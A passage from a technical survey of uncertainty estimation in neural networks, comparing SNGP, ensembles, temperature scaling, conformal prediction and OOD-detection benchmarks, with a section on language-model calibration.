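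The left side prevents collapse, and the right side prevents tiny changes in the input from moving the features far. With ten layers and $\alpha = 0.1$, distances can shrink to 0.35 of their original size or grow 2.6-fold. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they can shrink to a thousandth or grow 58-fold, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the network gets deeper.

To enforce the limit, the training procedure estimates each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If the norm exceeds a limit $c$, the procedure scales the matrix down to meet it. For example, with a limit of 0.9, it multiplies a matrix whose norm is 2 by 0.45. Designers tune $c$ on held-out data, because under a very strict limit each layer barely changes its input. The inequality also requires as many features as input numbers, but most networks compress their inputs into fewer features.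 Real SNGP networks therefore preserve distance only approximately.

The second change replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process that uses the RBF kernel on the features. An exact version would be too slow, because its cost grows with the cube of the number of training examples. SNGP approximates it by passing the features through 1,024 cosine units whose weights are random and fixed:

$$\Phi(x) = \sqrt{2/1024}\;\cos\bigl(W h(x) + b\bigr).$$

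Only the weights $\beta$ that combine these units into a score are learned, and the network trains in the usual way. During the last pass over the data, the procedure also adds up a matrix that records which directions in $\Phi$ the examples have covered. For two classes, it is

$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^{\top},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$. An example with $p_i = 0.5$ counts 25 times as much as one with $p_i = 0.99$. The variance of the score for a new input is $\Phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\Phi$, which is small in directions that the training examples covered well.

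The last step converts the variance into lower confidence by dividing the score:

$$\text{confidence} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\text{score}}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\text{variance}}}\right).$$

A score of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 if the variance is zero and 0.86 if it is 10. The divisor works like a temperature that varies by input. The variance has a ceiling, so the divisor alone could not stop the confidence from approaching 1 if the score kept growing. But the score of a Gaussian process with this kernel also returns towards zero far from the data, which brings the confidence down towards one half.

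The method is built so that confidence falls with distance from the training data, but how far it falls depends on the kernel's amplitude, which limits how large the variance can get. Liu and colleagues fit this amplitude on held-out examples from the training distribution.

### Results against a plain network and an ensemble

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with a plain network, a deep ensemble of ten plain networks and an ensemble of SNGP networks. They also tested the Gaussian process layer without the limit on the hidden layers. The last two rows give detection scores for networks trained on CIFAR-10, on the scale used earlier for HMC, where guessing gives 0.5:

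| | Plain | Gaussian process layer only | SNGP | Deep ensemble | SNGP ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, damaged CIFAR-10 (%) | 79.0 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| ECE, clean CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| ECE, damaged CIFAR-10 | 0.153 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
| ECE, damaged CIFAR-100 | 0.258 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| ECE, damaged ImageNet | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
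| Detecting house numbers | 0.946 | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| Detecting CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.914 | 0.920 |

SNGP barely changes accuracy but greatly improves calibration on damaged photographs. It roughly matches the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and clearly beats it on CIFAR-100. It also runs much faster than the ensemble. In the 2020 experiments, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 photograph, compared with 38.10 for the ensemble and 3.91 for the plain network.

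In the table, the Gaussian process layer alone does about as well as full SNGP on photographs, so preserving distance in the hidden layers seems to add little there. This casts some doubt on the explanation. In the 2020 paper's tests on damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, however, the Gaussian process layer alone had an ECE of 0.175, worse than the plain network's 0.153, and only the combination brought it down to 0.090. The two versions calculate their final probabilities differently, but the later paper reports that this choice makes little difference, so the reason for the discrepancy isn't clear.

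The hidden layers matter more in a test with text. A chatbot had to match requests to 150 services and recognise requests that fitted none of them. The detection score was 0.897 for the plain network, 0.941 with the Gaussian process layer alone, 0.969 for SNGP and 0.964 for the ensemble. The Gaussian process layer alone raised the ECE from the plain network's 0.024 to 0.075, while SNGP reduced it to 0.014.

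No method was good at detecting unfamiliar bacteria from their DNA. The networks learned ten classes of bacteria and had to flag as new sixty others that scientists discovered later. The plain network scored 0.640, SNGP 0.672 and the ensemble 0.671.

Data augmentation gave much better calibration and accuracy than SNGP on damaged CIFAR-10 photographs, but worse calibration on CIFAR-100. Training the plain network with AugMix, which mixes several distortions of each photograph, reduced its ECE on CIFAR-10 to 0.035 and raised its accuracy to 87.5%. On CIFAR-100, AugMix reduced the ECE only to 0.131, compared with SNGP's 0.060. Liu and colleagues note that the damaged test photographs are close to the augmented training examples, which helps to explain the large gain in accuracy. Training SNGP does not require knowledge of the likely damage.

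### Which distance is meaningful

The inequality preserves distance in the input space, which for photographs means differences between pixel values. That distance often has little to do with meaning. Brightening every pixel of a 28-by-28 digit by 0.1 moves it by 28 × 0.1 = 2.8. Turning eight black pixels white moves it about the same distance, √8, but can close the lower loop of a 5 and make it a 6. In text, adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

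Liu and colleagues respond by proving that the bounds also hold, in a looser form, for any well-behaved measure of meaning. If two inputs differ ten times as much in meaning as on the surface, the lower bound for that pair is ten times weaker. This rules out complete collapse, but it doesn't ensure that the inputs farthest away in the features are the ones most different in meaning. Fortuin and colleagues add that the network can still arrange its features more sensibly than the raw pixels, and that training encourages this because it improves prediction. That is plausible, but the same training task also causes collapse.

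SNGP also doesn't model label noise or uncertainty about its hidden weights, since it has only one set of them. Fortuin and colleagues therefore combine it with a component that estimates label noise, and they recommend an ensemble to capture uncertainty about the weights. The SNGP ensemble's large gain on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is consistent with this explanation.

### Gradual shifts

SNGP is one of several methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single pass through the network. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) compares several of these methods on distribution shifts that get steadily worse. DUQ measures how far an input's features are from the centre of the nearest class. DDU limits the hidden layers much as SNGP does, then fits a probability distribution to the training features and treats improbable features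 as a sign of uncertainty. MIR also fits such a distribution but prevents collapse by requiring that a second network be able to reconstruct the input from the features.

Most of these methods produce a score rather than a probability, so the researchers couldn't calculate ECE. They measured how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a right one. MC dropout, one of the baselines, switches off random units at prediction time and averages several passes:

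| Method | Damaged CIFAR-10 | Damaged CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

In the driving test, networks trained on daytime scenes had to label every pixel as the sun went down or the rain got heavier. DDU did worse than guessing on this test. SNGP was the best of the single-pass methods, but it was slightly behind the plain network on simulated driving, so Postels and colleagues overstate its record when they write that it consistently beats the plain network.

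The same methods were competitive at detecting photographs from other collections, so this weakness barely showed in their detection scores. A street at dusk is far from the training data in many respects, yet the network may still label the road correctly. The features reflect both the dusk and whatever makes a pixel hard to label, and a distance score mixes the two. SNGP probably does better than DDU and MIR because its confidence also depends on the class scores.

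Postels and colleagues tested whether stronger constraints on the hidden layers improve uncertainty estimates, as they should if preserving distance is what makes those estimates good. They used handwritten digits rotated in steps up to 180 degrees. Only MIR, which doesn't rely on distance in the input space, improved clearly as they strengthened its constraint. They suspect that pixel distance means little for images.

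More recent evidence partly supports the Gaussian process layer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models on satellite images with simulated cloud. Under heavy cloud, a Gaussian process output layer roughly halved the models' overconfidence at similar accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed one model's ECE (0.403 compared with 0.400). Ensembles helped somewhat. None of the three methods fully restored calibration.

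### When foreign images look more probable

Another way to judge familiarity is to learn the probability density of the inputs themselves. One type of density model is an invertible network, which turns an image $x$ into a code $z$ from which the image can be recovered exactly. It cannot suffer feature collapse because it discards nothing. If the codes of training images follow a standard bell curve, the density of an image is

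$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where the last term corrects for how much the network stretches the space around $x$.

Postels and colleagues note that density models remain vulnerable to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, even though one would expect foreign images to get a low density. In 2018, for example, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than they gave CIFAR-10 photographs.

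A simple invertible network can rate a flat grey picture as far more probable than any typical training photograph, even though it describes the differences between neighbouring pixels correctly. Suppose each code value is the difference between a pixel and its left neighbour, divided by 0.1, and that these differences in the training photographs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The stretching term is then the same for every image. Each code value $z_i$ lowers the log density by $z_i^2/2$, which averages 0.5 on training photographs. A small colour photograph has 3,072 values, which together lower its log density by about 1,500. A flat grey picture loses almost nothing because its neighbouring pixels are equal.

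In 2020, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues traced the failure of real invertible networks to a bias in the networks' architecture. These networks mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which is much the same in all photographs, and learn little about what the pictures show. Photographs of house numbers have large smooth areas that are easy to predict from their surroundings. Changing the architecture to make the networks rely more on content improved detection of unfamiliar images.

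Density is useful in some fields. For example, Kreiman and colleagues' Transformer gave lower probabilities to molecules on which other force fields made larger errors. Whether density indicates unfamiliarity depends on which regularities the architecture makes easy to learn.

### When distant questions have known answers

All these methods assume that distant answers are doubtful. Rocha and colleagues designed their test with a wave to break that assumption. The target is

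$$f(x, y) = \sin(x^2 + y^2),$$

and the 1,200 training points lie in a quarter ring between radius 1 and radius 2.2. The test asks for values between radius 2.2 and radius 4.

The wave depends only on $u = x^2 + y^2$ and repeats whenever $u$ grows by $2\pi \approx 6.28$. A test point at radius 3 has $u = 9$, and subtracting one period gives 2.72, which corresponds to radius 1.65, inside the training ring. The training data therefore contain the answer for that point if the period is known. At radius 2.5, $u$ is 6.25, and subtracting the period gives a value just below zero, which the training data don't cover. Shifting $u$ by whole periods brings 56.3% of the test points into the training range.

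The answerable questions lie roughly between radius 2.70 and 3.33 and beyond 3.68. The band right next to the training data is one of those where the period does not determine the answer, which explains why distance is misleading here and the answerable questions tend to be farther away. Their average distance to the nearest training point was 1.16, compared with 0.82 for the others, and a random answerable question is farther away than a random question from the other group 69% of the time. Disagreement in an ensemble of six networks was misleading in the same way, averaging 0.78 on the answerable questions and 0.57 on the others.

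Rocha and colleagues conclude that a distance score "abstains falsely" on the answerable questions. This criticism is fair only for a model that has learned the law. The ensemble's error was 4.43 on the answerable questions and 4.21 on the rest, even though the wave stays between −1 and 1. It should have reported high uncertainty for both groups, so a distance score that warned against all the ensemble's distant predictions would have been right.

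The 56.3% also depends on how much of the law one takes as known, which here is the wave's period but not its shape. With the whole formula, every question has a definite answer, because sin(6.25) is as easy to calculate as sin(9). Someone who knows only that nearby points have similar values can answer hardly any of the questions.

The exact model came from a search over formulas built from a fixed set of operations. When the set included the sine, the search found the right formula, which fitted the noise-free training data almost perfectly. Without the sine, it returned a wrong formula with no explicit warning. The only sign of a problem was a mean squared error of 0.022 on the training data, which would be harder to notice if the data were noisy. Ignoring distance from the training data is therefore safe only when there is good reason to believe the formula is right, and in this experiment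 the near-perfect fit provided one.

The test used distance to the nearest training point and ensemble disagreement. It did not include SNGP, but nothing in SNGP would make radius 3 count as familiar either, unless its features captured the repetition. A designer who knows about a regularity can avoid the conflict by applying it before measuring distance. For the wave, that means comparing positions within a period. For the O(2) ensemble, comparing radii and ignoring angles would lower confidence only at new radii, where the ensemble's errors grew.

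## Built-in uncertainty compared with post-hoc corrections

Built-in methods require a designer to choose a symmetry, a prior or a notion of distance before training begins. Post-hoc corrections do not require this choice because they leave the network's assumptions unchanged. Built-in methods therefore have to perform better to justify the extra work, and several large comparisons show how well the corrections work on unfamiliar inputs.

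### Corrections under increasing damage

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported that the networks of their day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. Depth, width, weight decay and batch normalization (a way of rescaling the values inside a network) all affected calibration. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets.

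Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such corrections survive a shift. They fitted the temperature on ordinary held-out photographs, then tested on photographs with 16 types of damage at five strengths each. In a task with online advertisements, where a network predicts whether someone will click, they replaced a growing share of the categories in the data with random ones. These are the ECE values across all the altered versions. Half of the versions had an ECE above the median, and a quarter had one above the upper quartile:

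| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | 0.254 |
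| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 |

Temperature scaling helped with mild damage but much less with severe damage, because the right temperature depends on the shift. Suppose a two-class network reports 95% confidence on clean photographs and gets 88% right. A temperature of 1.48 lowers its confidence to 88%. On blurred photographs, the network reports 90% confidence and gets 60% right. The same temperature lowers its confidence only to 82%. Matching the accuracy would take a temperature of 5.4, which an engineer can find only with labelled blurred photographs.

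The ensemble was the best method on badly damaged photographs. Its networks disagree more as the damage increases, which lowers its confidence without any new labels. Ovadia and colleagues found that networks with twice as many filters were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under moderate and severe damage, so the ensemble's benefit doesn't come simply from having more weights. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the improvement.

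The methods compared differently on the advertisements. The ensemble ranked the likely clicks better than the other methods at most strengths of the shift, but its ECE was no better than the plain network's, and temperature scaling made calibration worse. On shifted and rotated handwritten digits, variational inference did best by a wide margin, although it was the least accurate method on the original digits. It was also hard to train on ImageNet and on text. A method's success on small images therefore did not reliably predict its success elsewhere.

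These experiments are weak evidence about built-in structure because nearly all the methods used the same architecture on a given task. One exception was a CIFAR-10 network with a Gaussian process as its last layer. It did no better than the other last-layer methods, which did worse than the plain network on damaged photographs. SNGP, which also ends in a Gaussian process, later roughly matched an ensemble on damaged photographs. SNGP trains that layer together with the rest of the network, which may explain the difference.

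### Architecture families and calibration

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares architectures instead of corrections and finds that the most recent image classifiers, notably those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. In older networks, calibration tended to worsen with size and under distribution shift, but both trends were weaker in the newer ones. Higher accuracy therefore does not necessarily bring the decline in calibration that Guo and colleagues had described.

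This result might suggest that less built-in structure produces more honest confidence, because convolution is an assumption about photographs. Pre-training could also improve calibration by itself, since networks without convolutions usually train on very large image collections before they learn the final task. The paper concludes that architecture is a major factor and that neither pre-training nor model size fully explains the differences.

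That conclusion is reasonable, but its evidence on pre-training comes from varying the amount of data within BiT, a family of large convolutional networks. It can't show how well calibrated a network without convolutions would be after little pre-training. Families also differ in other ways, including the normalization and weight decay that Guo and colleagues had identified as influences on calibration. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of family matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of convolution.

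### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction works with any network and, unlike temperature scaling, offers a guarantee on familiar inputs. Suppose the plant-recognition app has 99 held-out photographs with known labels. Each photograph gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability the app assigned to the correct plant, so a higher score means a worse prediction. Let $q$ be the 90th smallest score. For a new photograph, the app lists every plant to which it assigns a probability of at least $1 - q$.

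The list contains the correct plant exactly when the new photograph's own score is at most $q$. If the new photograph and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the hundred is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%. In general, with $n$ held-out examples and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

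$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The network's confidence can be badly calibrated without affecting this argument. A poor network simply produces longer lists.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so good coverage on easy inputs can hide bad coverage on hard ones. This is how it fails under covariate shift. Suppose 80% of the held-out photographs are sunny and 20% are dim, as is typical in summer, while in November the proportions are reversed. The app's accuracy on each type stays the same:

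| Threshold $q$ | Coverage, sunny | Coverage, dim | Overall, summer | Overall, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 95% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 88% | 96% | 90% |

The engineer chooses 0.6 based on the summer data. In November, coverage falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%, although the app still reports 90%.

In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to repair this when the shift is known. Each held-out example gets the weight

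$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

which says how much more common such inputs have become. Sunny photographs get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and dim ones a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The threshold is now the lowest score at which the examples at or below it carry 90% of the total weight. (The exact version also counts the new input's own weight.) With 1,000 held-out photographs, a threshold of 0.8 covers 784 sunny and 176 dim ones, and their weight is 784 × 0.25 + 176 × 4 = 900 out of 1,000. The engineer therefore chooses 0.8, and coverage in November returns to 90%.

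The repaired lists are longer. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the minimum probability for listing a plant from 0.4 to 0.2, so a list can contain up to five plants instead of two. The weighted estimate is also less precise, because the 200 dim photographs carry most of the weight. By a common approximation, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, the 1,000 photographs give about as much precision as 308 equally weighted ones.

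In practice, engineers usually have to estimate the weights, for example by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. This requires new photographs but no labels. Reweighting works only if every kind of new input also occurred among the old ones. If it snows in November and no held-out photograph contains snow, there are no snowy photographs to weight more heavily. Maintaining coverage on kinds of input missing from the old data requires an assumption about them, such as a correct built-in symmetry. With rotation invariance, for example, the original threshold keeps its coverage at every angle without reweighting.

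### Benchmarks of OOD detection

Researchers have also proposed dozens of methods for OOD detection. The main practical choice is whether to compute a post-hoc score from an ordinary trained network or change how the network is trained. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark of these methods, found that those that change training generally did not outperform post-hoc scores, though the two could be combined.

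Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, repeated the comparison with 40 methods and stricter rules. In the earlier version, some of the unfamiliar images available for training belonged to the same categories as the test images, so a detector could learn in advance what it was supposed to find. The new version kept the two sets apart. The table gives detection scores, where guessing gives 0.5. The first three columns are for unfamiliar photographs that are hard to tell from familiar ones:

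| Method | CIFAR-10, hard | ImageNet with 200 classes, hard | ImageNet with 1,000 classes, hard | ImageNet with 1,000 classes, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability (post-hoc) | 0.880 | 0.833 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| KNN, distance to the nearest training features (post-hoc) | 0.906 | 0.816 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH, which removes weak activations before scoring (post-hoc) | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
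| RotPred, which also trains on recognising rotations | 0.927 | 0.816 | 0.765 | 0.900 |
| Outlier exposure, which trains on unfamiliar images | 0.948 | 0.848 | – | – |

No method was best on every dataset. ASH was the best method on the full ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it did much worse than using the highest class probability. KNN showed the opposite pattern. Methods that change training had an advantage on CIFAR-10 that disappeared on the full ImageNet, so the 2022 conclusion still looks right for large datasets but not for small ones.

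Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on a collection of unfamiliar images. It scored best on hard photographs wherever the researchers could test it. But on the easy photographs for the 200-class version of ImageNet, it scored 0.890, slightly below the 0.901 from using the highest class probability. They did not test it on the full ImageNet because it was hard to find training images that didn't overlap with the test images.

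Data augmentation and post-hoc scores worked well together. Training with AugMix, a mixture of distortions, raised ASH's score on hard ImageNet photographs from 0.782 to 0.822. When the highest class probability was used instead of ASH, the same training raised the score only from 0.760 to 0.775. AugMix had also improved calibration on damaged photographs.

The 40 methods include no distance-aware architecture such as SNGP, so the benchmark compares post-hoc scores with changed training but provides little evidence about built-in structure. Most of its results also concern new classes. Zhang and colleagues added a harder test in which a detector must flag new classes but accept damaged or stylised pictures of familiar ones, such as a blurry photo of a dog. All the current methods performed considerably worse on this test.

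### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores cannot solve out-of-distribution detection. A detector based on class probabilities measures whether the network is unsure which familiar label to choose, and one based on features measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution.

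A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two largely overlapped. A detector based on the distance between features scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. This is another case of feature collapse, and any score that uses only those features will be poor at detecting such inputs.

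Uncertainty about labels can also be high on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label may be right. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with unfamiliar ones, detectors based on class probabilities scored only about 0.6. Networks also give confident answers to many unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

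To estimate the best possible result, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. They call this classifier's remaining error irreducible, though it fell slowly with larger networks and more pre-training. Even the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model pre-trained on images from across the internet, still had an error above 5% on the hardest comparison, and the best actual detector had a higher error.

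Much of the gap between detectors and this limit came from irrelevant features. Choosing the most useful directions among the features improved a standard distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what to look for. Pre-training therefore explains a good part of the progress in detection by supplying better features, but it doesn't determine which of those features to use.

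"Irreducible" is too strong, because the limit applies only to linear classifiers on the last layer's features. A curved boundary or features from an earlier layer might separate images that these classifiers cannot. The experiment still shows how much information a detector would need beyond what its training data contain.

Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment with a Bayesian output layer, detection got worse as the training set grew and approached that of an ordinary network. This argument holds only if the data eventually determine all the weights. Some weights, such as those for border pixels that are always black, stay uncertain however many images the training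 set contains. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore reveal some kinds of unfamiliar input even after training on a large dataset, though not the kind in the experiment.

Modelling the density of the inputs doesn't avoid the problem either. In one of the paper's examples, familiar and unfamiliar values follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is much more likely to be unfamiliar, and its detection score is 0.855. A bad model that places the centre of the familiar data far below 0 gives higher values lower densities and scores 0.921, the best possible. Good detection depends on the ratio between the two densities, and only one of them can be estimated from the familiar data.

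Showing the network some unfamiliar examples supplies part of the missing information. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class containing cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

Outlier exposure also reduced accuracy by more than 10% in the paper's tests on photographs with covariate shift, a drawback that the detection benchmarks don't measure. Training a network to be unsure about a broad range of strange pictures apparently makes it less able to identify familiar things in them.

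A built-in invariance has the opposite effect, because an answer that stays the same under a shift can't be used to detect the shift. Li and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between generalising and detecting. This is persuasive for covariate shift, but label uncertainty still matters to users who want to know whether to trust an answer. They need calibrated confidence even if the input's origin remains unknown.

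In one of the paper's language tests, for example, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another treated almost all the sentence pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, as familiar. The paper counts this as a failure, but SNLI uses the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model's confidence is justified if its answers are correct.

### Language models

Conformal prediction is difficult to apply to text even without a shift, because each word depends on the ones before it, so successive predictions are not exchangeable. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) proposes a version for generated text that uses nearest neighbours. For each new word, the method finds the most similar situations in held-out texts and uses their scores to decide how many candidate words to keep. Its sets are smaller and contain the actual next word more often than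 those of other methods. This resembles the reweighting of photographs, but the weights change with every word.

Confidence in the next word is different from confidence that an answer is true. Pre-training gives a language model a reason to calibrate the former. If the next word is "yes" 70% of the time, the model minimises its log loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7. Further training often rewards the model for whole answers instead. Suppose it earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and says "yes" with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

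$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. Training then pushes the model towards certainty, although the answer is still wrong 30% of the time.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives the pre-trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) as 0.007 on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After further training, the ECE rose to 0.074, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less closely. This result covers one model and one type of question, and developers have changed their training methods since then. One possible remedy is to make the model state its confidence and penalize it according to the Brier score. If it has a 70% chance of being right, it then does best by stating 0.7.

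Ulmer also develops a post-hoc correction for models whose internal workings are not public. A second, smaller model predicts how likely an answer is to be right, using only the question and the answer, so it can be used with almost any language model. It is trained on the language model's success rates on groups of similar questions, and its estimates may be unreliable on kinds of questions missing from its training data.

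In 2022, Dustin Tran and colleagues tried to build uncertainty into large pre-trained models for images and text. Their project, Plex, added efficient ensembles and modified output layers to models much smaller than today's leading language models. Extending a distance-aware design to those larger models would also require a useful measure of distance. A question can resemble millions of training documents in wording and subject even if none of them contains the answer, so closeness to the training data would give little reason for confidence.

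The thesis also includes Ulmer and Cinà's proof that the uncertainty scores of ReLU classifiers settle at fixed values far from the data. The proof is a good reason not to expect honest uncertainty from a standard architecture by default, but it only covers inputs that grow without limit. It doesn't apply to most unfamiliar text, which consists of familiar words in new arrangements.

### What each approach costs

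The methods differ in when their costs arise and whether they require computation, data or knowledge:

| Method | Additional training | Computation per prediction | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One pass over held-out data | Unchanged | Labelled examples like the future inputs |
| Conformal prediction | One pass over held-out data | Almost unchanged | The same, plus weights if the inputs shift |
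| Deep ensemble of five | Four more networks | 5 times as much | Nothing specific to the task |
| MC dropout | Little | One pass for each sample | A suitable dropout rate |
| Outlier exposure | Training on extra images | Unchanged | Examples of unfamiliar inputs |
| SNGP | Little | About 1.6 times as long in one test | A meaningful notion of distance |
| Built-in symmetry | Depends on the architecture | Depends on the architecture and the code | A symmetry that the task really has |

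An ensemble also needs storage for every copy. MC dropout stores only one network, but Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 passes for each photograph. The benefit diminished after about five. Five copies are often practical for a small image classifier, but may not be for a language model that already fills many processors. In that case, a temperature or a small second model is much easier to add.

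The table understates the work temperature scaling takes because it leaves out refitting. A company that installs cameras in a new climate has to collect and label photographs there before it can fit a new temperature. Built-in rotation symmetry doesn't need refitting, because the camera's angle doesn't change what the picture shows. But correcting a wrong symmetry means changing the architecture and retraining the network, while an engineer with the right labels can replace a wrong temperature in minutes.
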